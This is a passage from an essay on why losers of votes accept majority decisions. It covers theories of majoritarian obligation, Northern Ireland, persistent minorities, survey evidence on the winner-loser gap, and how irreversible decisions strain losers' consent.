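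A duty to obey a majority may also exist only in some settings. Urfalino, in *The Conditions for Majoritarian Obligation*, argues that a majority's decision obliges the minority only if the voters form a real body with a common purpose, they have deliberated before voting, and the decision leaves intact what holds them together. His main case is a 1950 dispute among the Regents, the governing board of the University of California, over whether to dismiss professors who refused to swear that they were not Communists. In July the professors' defenders on the board won 10 to 9. In August the other side won 12 to 10, and 31 professors lost their jobs. The August vote would have been 12 to 11 if Admiral Nimitz, an absent Regent, had taken part.

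The historian Ernst Kantorowicz, who refused the oath, argued that the August vote had no authority. The Regents could vote on whether a professor was incompetent, he said, because competence was already a condition of the job, but they could not use a bare majority to add a political condition that destroyed the academic freedom a university exists to protect. Urfalino agrees with much of this, and thinks the vote became only a contest of numbers because it put the institution itself in question. Under his conditions the minority doesn't need to expect a later win, and the chance of one would not have repaired the August decision, even though the defenders had won only a month earlier.

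### Equal respect, fairness, good decisions and peace

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offers the best-known defence of majority rule as equal respect. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999) he starts from the fact that people need common policies but disagree about them in good faith. Majority voting gives each person's view the most weight it can have while giving everyone else's the same weight. Losers who refuse to go along are in effect claiming that their own judgment should count for more. This argument does not depend on the losers winning later, so it applies even to a vote that will never be repeated.

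Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher, makes a similar argument in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He thinks democracy lets people see that the community treats them as equals even when they disagree about justice. But he also thinks its authority weakens over a group that always loses, because that group has to live in a world others have shaped to suit themselves. In his view, every group should win on some issues, though nobody is owed a later victory on the issue they lost.

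Fairness may favour methods other than voting, even though it looks like the same reason for accepting defeat as the chance of winning later. Ganghof (2005), in *Politische Gleichheit und echte Mehrheitsdemokratie*, a German article defending majority rule, discusses a committee that must appoint a professor. Sixty percent of its members want Berta and 40 percent want Anton. Majority rule gives the whole post to Berta. If the post comes up for renewal every year, the committee could instead give her three years and him two. If it can't divide the post, it could let Anton's supporters choose the next appointment, or hold a lottery in which he has a 40 percent chance. The lottery is fair to the smaller side even in a single decision, whereas majority rule is fair to that side only if it wins on other occasions.

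Ganghof reports serious problems with dividing things this way. The minority may not be an organised group that anyone could compensate. There are several ways to divide, and people who disagree deeply about the decision will probably also disagree about which one to use. Giving the minority a veto to force a compromise would let it refuse every compromise and keep things as they are. Majority rule is often the fairest workable method, but that does not make it fair to everyone.

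Another argument for accepting defeat is that majorities tend to be right. Condorcet proved that if each voter independently has a better than even chance of choosing the correct one of two options, the majority is more likely to be correct than any single voter, and almost certain to be correct when there are enough voters. If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9 percent. Jean-Jacques Rousseau went further and wrote that if he lost a vote, this proved only that he had been mistaken about what the people as a whole wanted.

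Gosepath (2001), in *Democracy out of Reason?*, doubts that voters are equally competent, or that they usually do better than a coin toss, especially when there are more than two options. Voters who watch the same television and share the same prejudices are also not independent. Where the argument holds, the losers have a reason to accept a result whether or not they will win later. They also have a reason to want another vote, since some majorities will be wrong. Kelsen disliked Rousseau's version because it would make it unreasonable to keep opposing a decision after the majority had made it.

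Gosepath thinks majority rule is justified only pragmatically, because requiring unanimity would leave groups unable to act. This justification doesn't depend on the losers winning later, but Gosepath adds that the constitution must protect basic rights and prevent permanent minorities.

Peace gives losers a moral reason to accept defeat as well as a selfish one, because a war would also hurt neighbours, children and people who never voted. This moral reason applies even to losers who will never win. But winners have the same reason to avoid a war and could also avoid one by giving way, so the value of peace doesn't settle which side should yield. If the minority must always yield because fighting would be terrible, then the most ruthless majorities have the strongest claim to obedience, because fighting them would do the most harm.

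### How often a voter wins

Losers may also have reason to accept a voting rule because they will win more often under it than under any other. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae compared voting rules in this way, and the same year Michael Taylor gave a general proof that simple majority rule gives each person the best chance of getting their way. The result holds if people choose the rule before they know what they will vote on, each is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, whatever the others do, and every decision matters equally to them.

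Lagerspetz illustrates the result with five voters, who can vote for or against a proposal in 32 different combinations. Under majority rule, a voter loses only when at most one other person agrees with them, which happens in 10 combinations. They get their way in the other 22, or 69 percent. If a proposal needs four votes, they get their way in 20. If it needs all five, they get their way in 17, because anyone who wants a change loses unless everybody else wants it too.

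The advantage shrinks quickly as the group grows. By the same reasoning, a voter among 101 people gets their way about 54 percent of the time, and a voter among a million about 50.04 percent. Lagerspetz uses the theorem to argue that a majority should never be able to install a dictator, since a dictator chosen at random would agree with any given person only half the time. This argument is extremely weak in a country of a million voters if they make up their minds independently.

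When opinion is lopsided, majority rule gives each voter a better chance of winning than a randomly chosen dictator would. If 60 percent of people are on one side of every question, and everyone is equally likely to be among them, each voter wins 60 percent of the time under majority rule. Under a random dictator, each would win only 52 percent of the time, because that is how often two people picked at random agree.

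This argument depends on each person having the same chance of being in the majority. If the same 60 percent win every time, people still win 60 percent of the time on average, but some always win and the rest never do. Lagerspetz describes a community of ten in which the same six outvote the same four on everything. The four may speak, propose and vote, but they have no more influence than if they had no vote.

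Rae and Taylor offer a reason to choose majority rule in advance, and it applies to a single vote as well as to many. It gives someone who has already lost a good reason to accept defeat only if they were as likely to win as anyone else. Winning most votes would also be little comfort to someone who lost the few they cared about.

### Coalitions that shift

Losers can sometimes win before the next election, because the people who beat them on one issue may need their votes on another. Suppose a country has three groups of equal size: farmers, factory workers and shopkeepers. Workers and shopkeepers want cheap imported food, farmers and workers want shops to close on Sundays, and farmers and shopkeepers want lower wages. If each issue is decided by majority vote, every group loses once and wins twice.

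Nicholas Miller, an American political scientist, took this idea further in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983). Theorists had long worried that majorities can keep replacing one decision with another. Suppose the three groups must divide 90 million dollars, and the farmers and workers agree to take 45 each. The shopkeepers can offer the farmers 50 and keep 40, which both prefer. The workers, left with nothing, can then offer the shopkeepers 45, and so on. Some majority would always prefer a different division. Miller argued that this instability helps to keep democracies stable, because any winning coalition can be broken up, so losers don't have to give up.

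Miller's argument gives losers a hope of winning without a change of government, and it applies to both elections and parliaments. But it requires someone in the majority to be willing to bargain with them. If the shopkeepers would never bargain with the farmers, whatever the farmers offered, the farmers could lose forever.

### Northern Ireland from 1921 to 1972

When Britain partitioned Ireland in 1921, about two-thirds of the people in Northern Ireland were Protestants, most of whom wanted to remain in the United Kingdom. The rest were Catholics, most of whom wanted a united Ireland. The Ulster Unionist Party won every election to the regional parliament at Stormont and governed until March 1972, when the British government suspended that parliament and began ruling directly from London.

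Nationalists sometimes lost even where they were the majority. In 1967 Catholic voters in the city of Londonderry, or Derry, outnumbered the others by 14,429 to 8,781, but the ward boundaries gave Unionists 12 of the 20 council seats. Fair boundaries would have corrected that, but they would not have changed who governed Northern Ireland. Unionists won 40 of the 52 seats in its 1921 election and 32 in 1925, although both elections used proportional representation, which Ganghof regards as part of a genuine majority democracy. The Unionists abolished that system for later elections.

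Nationalist members could speak at Stormont when they chose to attend, but the only law historians usually credit to them is a 1931 law protecting wild birds. This is a difficulty for Su's thesis, *How to Justify Democracy to the "Constant Losers"*, which argues that having a say in public affairs gives democracy its moral authority, even over people who cannot have equal influence on the outcome. Su also wants the majority to justify its decisions publicly, and the Unionist government did little to justify its decisions to nationalists. But a better explanation would not have changed their housing, jobs or policing.

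Protestant and Catholic workers shared interests in housing and employment, so by Miller's reasoning they could have joined forces on some issues. The Northern Ireland Labour Party sometimes attracted both. But many Protestants saw any vote against the Unionists as a risk to the union with Britain, so the majority stayed united on all the other issues too.

In the coin-toss model, Northern Ireland under Unionist rule is the case in which the incumbent always wins. Most nationalists nevertheless obeyed the law for decades, and the Irish Republican Army's campaign of 1956 to 1962 ended for lack of support. The model can explain this, since a rebellion would have failed. It doesn't show that nationalists had good reason to accept the Unionists' right to govern them, which many plainly did not accept. From 1968, police and loyalists attacked nationalists who demanded civil rights, and armed groups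 on both sides took up the conflict. Nearly 500 people died in 1972 alone.

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 changed the rules so that nationalists could share the government with unionists without first becoming the majority. Some decisions need support from both. The British government must also hold a referendum on Irish unity if a majority seems likely to vote for it, and if the vote fails, at least seven years must pass before another. At the 2021 census, 45.7 percent of people were from Catholic backgrounds and 43.5 percent from Protestant ones. The minority may yet become the majority, as Kelsen said a minority could, but the nationalists of 1921 did not live to see it.

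### What persistent minorities can object to

If everyone's vote counts equally, it is hard to say what is wrong with outvoting the same people every time. *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (Abizadeh, 2021) argues that members of the minority have less power, because a person's power depends partly on how many others are disposed to act in the same direction. On this view, majority rule itself can violate political equality, and equality may sometimes require institutions that give minorities extra weight, such as federalism.

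Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, test this with an imaginary country in which 2,000,001 white voters always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters always vote against it. The black voters clearly have a complaint. But no single voter, white or black, could change the result by switching sides, so as individuals they seem equally powerless.

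Abizadeh can find a difference only by supposing that whatever changed one white voter's mind would have changed the others' minds too. Ingham and Kolodny compare this to crediting a man with power over the weather because he prays for rain only when it is forecast. If he had not prayed, the forecast would probably have been dry, and so would the day, but his prayers don't cause the rain.

They suggest other complaints the black voters might have: that their wishes go unmet in vote after vote, that the laws oppress them, or that white people as a group have more power than black people as a group. Each complaint calls for a different remedy. If oppression is the whole problem, a bill of rights that judges enforce might be enough. If the problem is that the group never influences anything, it needs a share in making decisions.

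Ingham and Kolodny also ask why Abizadeh's argument would not entitle libertarians or Bolsheviks to extra votes, since other voters reject them every time. Abizadeh restricts his claim to groups that people belong to through their place in society, such as race or language, but Ingham and Kolodny see nothing in his account of power to justify the restriction. The reason each group loses may justify it better. Libertarians have had a hearing and failed to convince enough people, while the white voters in the example benefit from not being convinced.

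The American legal scholar Lani Guinier, in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), defended majority rule on the condition that majorities change. She argued that a majority fixed along racial lines lacks this justification for ruling alone, and that the majority and minority should take turns. As an example, she described how her four-year-old son answered a magazine puzzle in which four children wanted to play tag and two wanted to play hide-and-seek. He decided that they would play both, one after the other.

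One of Guinier's remedies was cumulative voting. If a county elects seven commissioners, each voter gets seven votes and may give them all to one candidate. Any group with more than an eighth of the voters can then be sure of a seat if it concentrates its votes. Chilton County in Alabama elected its first black commissioner this way in 1988. But a group that wins one seat can still lose every decision, because the other six commissioners can outvote its member.

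Arend Lijphart, a Dutch-American political scientist, argued that majority rule is undemocratic and dangerous in deeply divided societies because the groups it shuts out will stop being loyal. He recommended governments that include all the main groups, with each group having a veto on vital matters, a proportional share of public jobs and money, and self-rule. Northern Ireland's settlement follows much of this advice, but either large party can bring down the shared government by leaving it. The region went without one for three years from 2017 and two more from 2022.

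Ganghof accepts vetoes for structural minorities such as these but not as a general rule, because a veto favours whoever prefers the status quo. Vetoes can also protect the wrong people. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, notes that some limits on majority rule protect armies, monarchs and religious authorities that are already powerful.

Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, proposes more majority voting instead. Everyone has several identities, he argues, so if a country holds frequent referendums, nobody will lose them all. This would help where a governing party bundles many issues together, as the Unionists did. Protestant and Catholic tenants could have voted together on housing. It would not help much on the border, the issue that divided them. Most nationalists boycotted Northern Ireland's 1973 border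 referendum because they knew the result in advance, and almost 99 percent of those who voted chose the United Kingdom.

### Losing again and again, or losing once for good

A persistent minority may lose a hundred votes on laws that could all still be repealed after a new generation, a split in the majority or a change of electoral system. Its complaint is that it keeps losing. Any one of the defeats might be acceptable if other people lost just as often. Voters who keep losing tend to become less satisfied with democracy than those who lose once.

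Someone can also win nearly every vote but lose one whose result is permanent. The pattern of wins and losses may then be fair, but the loser cannot reopen that decision. Of the usual remedies for a persistent minority, taking turns is impossible if the first turn leaves nothing for later ones, and seats or vetoes help only if the person has them before the vote.

Some arguments for accepting defeat are weaker when the decision is permanent. Waldron's argument from equal respect still applies, because everyone's judgment counted equally in the vote. Kelsen's argument from freedom does not, because the decision will continue to bind people after the majority that wanted it has gone. In the early 1980s Claus Offe and Bernd Guggenberger made a related objection to majority decisions on nuclear power in West Germany. Condorcet's theorem still applies, but if the majority is wrong, nobody can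 correct the mistake. The Rae–Taylor result assumes that every decision matters equally, so it is little use when one decision matters more than all the others combined.

The flooding of a Welsh valley involved both kinds of defeat. In 1957 the British Parliament allowed the English city of Liverpool to dam the Tryweryn valley for its water, although 35 of the 36 members of parliament from Wales opposed the bill. The reservoir opened in 1965, over the Welsh-speaking village of Capel Celyn. Welsh members were always a small minority in a parliament of about 630. Parliament later addressed that by giving Wales its own legislature, but when it first met in 1999, the village was still under water.

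## What surveys and experiments show about people who lose votes

In 1988 Canada held a general election that was largely about a free trade agreement with the United States, and the Conservative government that had negotiated the agreement won. The political scientists Richard Nadeau and André Blais then examined whether people thought the result gave the government the right to implement the agreement. Among the winners 93 percent thought so, compared with 58 percent of the losers, according to *Emotions, Cognitions and Moderation*, a later paper on the Brexit referendum by Nadeau, Bélanger and Atikcan.

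Much of the research on losers builds on an analysis that Nadeau and Blais published in 1993. It covered Canada's 1988 election, in which the main issue was a free trade agreement with the United States. Their question was whether the election result gave the government the right to go ahead with the agreement. This came close to measuring consent because it was about one decision that the losers had voted against. Roughly four in ten losers did not say the government had that right, yet the agreement took effect in January 1989.

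Later researchers mostly relied on a different question, which many surveys repeat every year or two: how satisfied are people with the way democracy works in their country? The winner-loser gap is the difference in satisfaction between people whose side won and people whose side lost. The standard work on it, *Losers' Consent* (2005) by Christopher Anderson, Blais and three colleagues, compares winners and losers in old and new democracies. Researchers have almost always found that people are more satisfied when their side wins. *Winner-loser effects in contentious constitutional referenda* (van der Eijk and Rose, 2020) puts the usual gap at 5 to 10 percent of the scale.

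Winning an election could change someone's opinion of democracy for three reasons. Winners can expect policies they like, which is the explanation closest to Przeworski's. Winning also feels good. And people like their beliefs to be consistent, so a loser may find it easier to think badly of the system than to accept that most voters rejected a good party.

In several countries, both winners and losers became more satisfied with democracy after an election, but winners gained more. A gap between the two groups therefore doesn't mean that losing turned anyone against democracy.

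### Losing twice in a row

Anderson and colleagues also argued that a second consecutive defeat hurts more than a first. This is roughly what we should expect if losers accept defeat because they think they will win later, since each new defeat gives them reason to doubt their chances. But the claim relies on surveys that sampled different people each time, so they had to assume that a party's current supporters had also voted for it in the past.

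Other political scientists later tested the claim by following the same people over time in a Dutch panel, whose members are drawn at random from the population register. Between 5,394 and 6,811 people answered each year from 2007 to 2012. They reported how they had voted in the national elections of 2006, 2010 and 2012, and rated democracy and institutions such as parliament, the police and political parties. Dutch governments are coalitions, so it isn't obvious who has lost. The researchers therefore ran each analysis twice, once counting people as losers if their party went into opposition and once if its share of the vote fell.

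The researchers compared people who had lost two elections in a row with people who had lost only one of the two. Each cell in the table below covers four tests, one for each combination of two pairs of elections and two definitions of losing, for sixteen in all.

| People who lost twice, compared with | Satisfaction with democracy | Political trust |
|---|---|---|
| People who won and then lost | No lower in any test | No different in two tests, higher in two |
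| People who lost and then won | No lower in any test | Lower in all four tests, by 2.1 to 7.1 percent |

Most of the fall of 2.1 to 7.1 percent could be the ordinary difference between winning and losing the latest election, because the comparison group had just won. It does not show that a second defeat does more damage than a first. The researchers also checked whether the two groups were already drifting apart before the second election. They found this only for the 7.1 percent estimate, so they don't treat it as an effect of losing. The other three estimates run from 2.1 to 4.5 percent.

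People who won and then lost are a better comparison for testing Anderson and colleagues' claim, because both groups have just lost and only their histories differ. Repeated losers did no worse than this group, and in 2012 they gained trust relative to it. That gain probably had little to do with losing. Supporters of the Party for Freedom, Geert Wilders's radical right party, were all in the group that had won and then lost, and they distrusted institutions long before the election. When the researchers left them out, the gain disappeared, and on the vote-share definition repeated losers trusted institutions less. This is weak support for the claim.

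People who lost and then won were no more satisfied than people who lost twice, even though winners are usually more satisfied than losers. The researchers suggest that satisfaction is mostly a judgment about how things have gone, whereas trust is partly a prediction of how institutions will behave. If they are right, trust is closer to what Przeworski's argument is about. Losing does relatively little harm in the Netherlands, because many parties share power and a party can enter government with a modest share of the vote. Two defeats there may be much milder than two defeats in Britain.

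Researchers can randomly assign people to lose a mock vote, which they can't do in a real election. In early 2019 a team in Ireland had 2,146 people vote in three mock referendums, on shortening the wait for a divorce, lowering the voting age and removing a constitutional article about women's life in the home. After each vote the researchers announced an invented majority, so chance decided whether a person won or lost.

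People who lost the first vote scored 1.79 points lower than the winners on a seven-point scale of willingness to "accept and comply with" the decision. Each earlier defeat slightly lowered acceptance of a later one. People who had lost once or twice were no less satisfied with democracy, and no less trusting of politicians and parliament, than people who had won every time. Only those who lost all three votes were less satisfied and less trusting, and their trust was just 0.7 points lower on a 40-point scale.

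People may blame the system only after several defeats without a win. However, three votes in a few minutes are very different from twelve years in opposition, and these votes did not change Irish law. The survey question also does not distinguish complying with a decision from accepting it.

### A gap that has almost doubled

Stephen Dawson (2026), in *The development of the winner-loser gap*, combined about 1.2 million survey responses from 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024. He put all the answers about satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100 percent and estimated the gap between winners and losers for each year, allowing for age, gender, education and country. The gap grew from 5.5 points to 10.3. Winners were about as satisfied at the end as at the beginning, but losers became less satisfied and are now hardly more satisfied than people who don't vote.

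Because rich countries are easier to survey than poor ones, Dawson also weighted the results by population and found about the same trend. That trend is an average, and countries differed. In Britain, winners stayed about as satisfied as before, while losers became much less satisfied. In Poland, the gap grew because winners became more satisfied. In the United States, satisfaction fell on both sides, slightly more among winners, so the gap shrank a little.

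Dawson considered two explanations for the growing gap. One is that democratic institutions have weakened in many countries, so winners can do more and losers have less protection. The other is that people now dislike the opposing side more, which makes defeat more painful. He tested whether the gap grew within a country as its score on an index of electoral democracy fell, and whether it grew as polarization rose. The gap grew by about 0.165 points a year, and weakening institutions accounted for 0.045 of that, or 27 percent. Polarization accounted for 17 percent, but the uncertainty range ran from below zero to 57 percent, so it may have had no effect.

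This makes institutions the likelier cause, though by less than it first seems. The plausible range for institutions is 15 to 47 percent, which lies inside the range for polarization. Dawson also used a single polarization score for each country, because most of the surveys didn't ask people how they felt about rival parties. Nearly three quarters of the growth remains unexplained, and something like a long economic crisis could both weaken institutions and anger the losers.

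Dawson's figures fit the coin-toss model, in which losers are worse off when winners take more and are harder to remove. But losers can become much less satisfied without any of them refusing to obey, and his data can't show how many would refuse.

### Why satisfaction is a poor measure of consent

Lévesque accepted a result that made him miserable, and a satisfaction survey would have counted him as discontented. An opposition voter who accepts the election result but is dismayed when the government packs the courts also widens the measured gap in satisfaction between winners and losers.

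In a Brexit survey of 1,514 people in early July 2016, Nadeau, Bélanger and Atikcan found that satisfaction with democracy varied widely among those who had lost. Of the Remain voters who thought the government should accept the result, 57 percent were satisfied, compared with 37 percent of those who wanted a second referendum or were undecided. Among Leave voters, the figure was 52 percent. Comparing only winners with losers, 52 percent against 45, would hide the 20-point difference between the two groups of Remain voters.

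Defeat seems to affect people's satisfaction with democracy much more than their support for it. In New Zealand in 2017, a small party that people expected to back the National government chose Labour instead while a survey was under way. National's voters suddenly became losers, and their satisfaction with democracy dropped noticeably. But in the wider research, which ScienceBlog summarised, winners and losers differed by only about 0.06 points on a five-point scale in their support for basic democratic norms.

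In *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?*, Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026) asked 5,370 German adults to rate the acceptability of invented election results from 0 to 10. Each person read five results, which gave the seats in parliament, the governing parties and the chancellor's party. People rated 55 percent of the results below the midpoint, and in 23 percent of cases they said they would probably join a protest.

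Which parties governed mattered most. Supporters of the Greens gave an average of 5.52 when the AfD, a far-right party, was out of government and 2.46 when it was in. Among AfD supporters, the average fell only from 5.02 to 4.42 when the Greens were in government. The number of parties in the coalition and whether the largest party held the chancellorship made little or no difference.

These figures look alarming, but the invented results sometimes put parties with very different politics into the same coalition.

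## Why decisions that cannot be undone strain the argument

Most of the surveys and experiments on losing concern results that a later vote could change. But a majority can also write a law that nobody has the legal power to repeal, or do something whose effects outlast the law. It can also take away the power to decide again, for example by abolishing elections. In each case, today's losers may be unable to get what they wanted by winning later.

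### Laws, effects and the power to decide again

*Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (Andrae 2017), a German study of whether democracies should keep their decisions reversible, distinguishes revisable laws from reversible decisions. A law is revisable if a later majority has the legal power to change it. A decision is reversible if people can undo its effects in the world at a bearable cost. Parliament could have repealed the act that let Liverpool flood the Tryweryn valley, but that would not have brought back the village.

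Przeworski wrote in 1991 that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively". Andrae quotes the line and comments that it means something only if people can undo the effects of decisions as well as change laws.

Laws are often less permanent than their wording suggests. Germany's "eternity clause" is an exception. It forbids any constitutional amendment that would touch human dignity or the basic democratic and federal order, and it has held since 1949. Several early American state constitutions contained similar promises. North Carolina's, written in 1776, said that its declaration of rights "ought never to be violated on any pretense whatsoever", but the state has since replaced its constitution twice. Some decisions are legally hard to reverse because they involve somebody else. A government that cancels a treaty can't revive it unless the other countries agree.

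An effect is strictly irreversible if nobody can undo it at any price, and Andrae's main example is nuclear waste. A country that has used nuclear power can switch to wind and solar, but it must still store the waste safely for ten thousand years or more. The German opponents of nuclear power eventually won, and the last three reactors shut down in April 2023. Germany's reactors left behind high-level waste that will fill about 1,900 large casks. The country planned to choose a burial site in 2031, but may not do so until 2074, according to *Für mehr Tempo in der Endlagerung hochradioaktiver Abfälle* (Ott, Röhlig and colleagues, 2024).

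A decision is de facto irreversible if people could reverse it in principle, but only at a cost that no later majority would accept. Demolishing a building is usually irreversible in this sense. Builders can make a faithful copy, and Andrae argues that a replacement counts as restoration if it serves people about as well as the original. He calls a cost prohibitive only when a whole society is unwilling to bear it even though it would prefer the alternative.

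By that standard, some demolitions are reversible. The East German government blew up Berlin's royal palace in 1950 and later built the Palace of the Republic on part of the site. After reunification, Germany spent more than 100 million euros on removing the East German building, then about 680 million on a museum with copies of the old palace's façades. Few demolished buildings attract that much money. Andrae also counts currency reforms and the change from a planned economy to a market one as de facto irreversible, because so many people rearrange their lives around the new system that going back would be ruinous.

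Voters can lose the power to decide again openly, as when a parliament votes to end elections, or gradually. According to Chaloupek's (2004) review of *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, an essay collection by the German political scientist Claus Offe, Offe holds that majorities can decide legitimately only within a legal and practical framework that they can't vote on. Without such a framework, a party could win once and then make its power permanent.

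Governments also use ordinary policy to restrict their successors. Andrae mentions a 1989 economic analysis of this, whose examples were Margaret Thatcher's reforms in Britain and the settlements that Likud governments built in the occupied territories. He suggests that politicians may want permanence for good reasons but also for selfish ones, since it gives them a legacy.

### The argument from the German protests

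In the 1970s and early 1980s, many West Germans protested against nuclear power stations and NATO's plan to deploy new American nuclear missiles in their country. Elected governments had approved both. Some protesters normally obeyed the law but thought a majority had no right to make these particular decisions for them.

The missile dispute reached parliament on 22 November 1983. The Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 10/36* (1983) lists rival motions from the governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Greens, and the government won by 286 votes to 226. The Greens had wanted a consultative vote of the public. Their bill (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung einer konsultativen Volksbefragung*) quoted the Social Democrat Carlo Schmid, who warned in 1958 that it could be dangerous to condemn the people to four years of silence, especially on what they believed was a matter of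 life and death.

The essays that Guggenberger and Offe (1984), in *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie*, collected on the limits of majority rule came out of these disputes. The part of their argument that bears on losers' consent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who lose a vote accept the result because they may win a later one.
2. Winning later matters to them only if it can restore what they lost.
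3. An irreversible decision takes away something that no later victory can restore.
4. So people who lose a vote on an irreversible decision don't have this reason to accept it.

The conclusion does not say that they have no reason to accept the result, or that they will rebel.

In the foreword to his collected essays, *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, Offe (2003) explains that political institutions come with reasons for following their rules, and that these reasons depend on assumptions about society. If the assumptions turn out to be false, people have less reason to regard the rules as binding. On this view, majority rule works well for decisions people can reverse, such as tax rates, and badly for those they can't, such as nuclear waste. According to Chaloupek, Offe wanted to improve majority rule with devices such as federalism and more proportional representation, rather than abandon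 it. He rejected the alternative of expecting only party competition and peaceful changes of government from democracy, a view close to Przeworski's minimalist conception.

A country can exempt some decisions from simple majority rule and still be a democracy. The Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio points out in *Die Mehrheitsregel* (1984), a chapter in Guggenberger and Offe's volume, that no democracy uses simple majority rule for everything.

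In *The Limits of Legitimation*, the German sociologist Vobruba (2006) used the argument to predict that the more clearly an outvoted minority can expect to reverse a decision, the more likely it is to accept it. He adds that minorities are less likely to accept a decision if they care about it much more than the majority does, or if they live together in one territory, because then they could leave.

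Vobruba was writing about the European Union, where governments treated a vote against further integration as reversible but a vote in favour as final. Denmark rejected the Maastricht treaty in 1992 and approved it in 1993, and Ireland twice rejected a treaty and approved it in a second referendum the following year. Neither country held a third referendum on any of these treaties. Vobruba thought that the more momentous decision, the vote for integration, should be the easier one to reverse. He recommended qualified majorities for basic questions and welcomed the exit clause in the draft European constitution. The Lisbon treaty later included a similar clause, which Britain used to leave.

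His prediction is plausible, but he doesn't test it. He also notes that weak minorities have to give in whatever they think of a decision. If so, an observer can't tell from their behaviour alone whether reversibility made a difference.

### How much the winners can lock

We can use the coin-toss model to calculate how much of the pie the winners can make permanent before the losers would do better to fight. In the worked example, the winners take 0.7 of the pie each term and the losers get 0.3. With a fair coin, complying is worth 4.8 to the losers and fighting is worth 4.

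Now suppose today's winners can permanently fix the division of a fraction f of the pie, the locked share. The locked share stays divided 70 to 30 whoever wins later, and the two sides keep tossing a coin for the rest.

If the winners locked everything, the losers would get 0.3 in every term forever, which is worth 3. If the winners locked nothing, complying would be worth 4.8. For anything in between:

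Value of complying = (1 − f) × 4.8 + f × 3 = 4.8 − 1.8f

The losers stop complying when this falls below 4, which happens once f exceeds 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44. So they will tolerate permanent defeat on up to about 44% of what is at stake, as long as they have an even chance of winning the rest.

They tolerate less if they are unlikely to win later:

| Chance that the incumbent wins again | Value of complying if nothing is locked | Largest locked share the losers tolerate |
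|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 4.64 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 4.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.944 | 4.00 | 0 |

A permanent decision that would be safe in a country where power changes hands often could start a revolt in one where it rarely does. Losers there already expect to gain little from later elections, and a permanent decision leaves them expecting even less.

How the locked part is divided matters as much as its size. If the losers get none of it, complying is worth 4.8 × (1 − f), and they stop complying when f passes one sixth. If they get 40 percent of it, complying is never worth less than 4, so the winners could lock the whole pie without a revolt. If they get half, they are slightly better off with everything locked than with the coin toss, because they no longer have to spend the first term with only 0.3.

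The same arithmetic applies to risks. Suppose a decision has some probability, p, of permanently taking everything from the losers, and otherwise changes nothing. Complying is then worth 4.8 × (1 − p), so the losers would rather fight if p is more than one in six. This assumes that fighting would remove the danger, whoever won.

These thresholds also assume that fighting can undo the lock. It often can if the winners have locked something in by law, because a successful rebellion could replace the constitution. It can't if the effect is physical. Suppose the winners have locked 60 percent of the pie in a way that even a war could not undo. Complying is worth 3.72 to the losers. Fighting gives them a 45 percent chance of the remaining 40 percent of the pie, plus their fixed 30 percent of the locked part, minus the cost of 0.5, for a total of 3.1. They therefore comply, even though f is 0.6,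 far above the threshold of 0.44.

Before the lock takes effect, the losers can still stop the decision, so fighting is worth 4, as in the original example, while complying is worth only 3.72. In the model, then, the dangerous period runs from the vote until nobody can undo the result. After that, the losers have lost more, but they can't win anything back by fighting.

This fits some of what opponents of nuclear power did. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany, and the reactor was never built. They had reason to act early, since occupying a finished plant would not have made its waste disappear. Because protest cannot undo an irreversible decision, peace afterward is weak evidence that the losers accept it.

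### Every decision leaves something behind

Guggenberger and Offe's argument needs some limit on what counts as irreversible, because every decision has some permanent effects. The household in the tax example never got its 2,000 dollars back. A child who spends six years in a bad school can't repeat them in a good one. If any permanent loss released the losers from accepting a result, majorities could hardly decide anything.

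The locked share deals with this by making irreversibility a matter of degree. The 2,000 dollars is a small part of what the household has at stake over a lifetime of elections, while someone who loses their home and community to a reservoir loses a much larger part. But nobody can measure f the way an economist can measure a tax, and the winners will probably describe their decision as easy to change when the losers have good reason to call it permanent.

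Even careful people misjudge which decisions are irreversible. According to Andrae, Offe listed decisions about the military and armaments, along with nuclear power, as examples of strict irreversibility. But in December 1987, four years after the Bundestag vote, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, and by 1991 those in West Germany were gone. Nobody could have reversed the nuclear war that the protesters feared, but it didn't happen. The Bundestag had voted to run a risk, and once the danger had passed there was nothing left to undo. The protesters could still reasonably complain that the majority had risked their lives.

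New technology can also make a decision easier to reverse than people expected. Andrae wonders whether scientists may one day revive extinct species. However, nobody should accept a loss today just because a future invention might reverse it.

A bigger difficulty is that doing nothing can be irreversible too. Andrae argues that in the long run a society is better off choosing reversible options. A country that stays out of nuclear power can still build reactors later, but one that has built them can't get rid of the waste. This comparison leaves out what the country does in the meantime. If it burns coal instead, the smoke will kill people and much of the carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries.

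A rule that irreversible decisions need a two-thirds majority would not protect everyone from irreversible harm, because a third of the voters could impose the irreversible effects of inaction on the rest. Such a rule is easier to defend when waiting does little harm, as in deciding whether to demolish a disused building, than when the harm grows every year.

### Winning something else instead

People who can't win back what they lost may still win other things. A farmer who loses a field to a motorway may later gain more from a new hospital nearby. The argument is weakest here, because its second premise is that a later victory matters only if it restores the loss. In the model, the losers still comply when a third of the pie is locked, since they have an even chance of controlling the other two thirds.

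Vobruba allows for something similar. He thought opponents of European integration might come to accept it afterwards, even without expecting to reverse it, if it was a great success and they shared in the benefits.

But some things cannot be replaced once lost. Vobruba says democrats would never consider it legitimate for a majority to decide on a minority's right to use its own language. People who lose their language, religion or home usually don't think of these as shares of a larger good, where another share could make up for them. The coin-toss model treats everything as one divisible good, so it probably understates how badly they would take the loss.

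### Other reasons, and who else should decide

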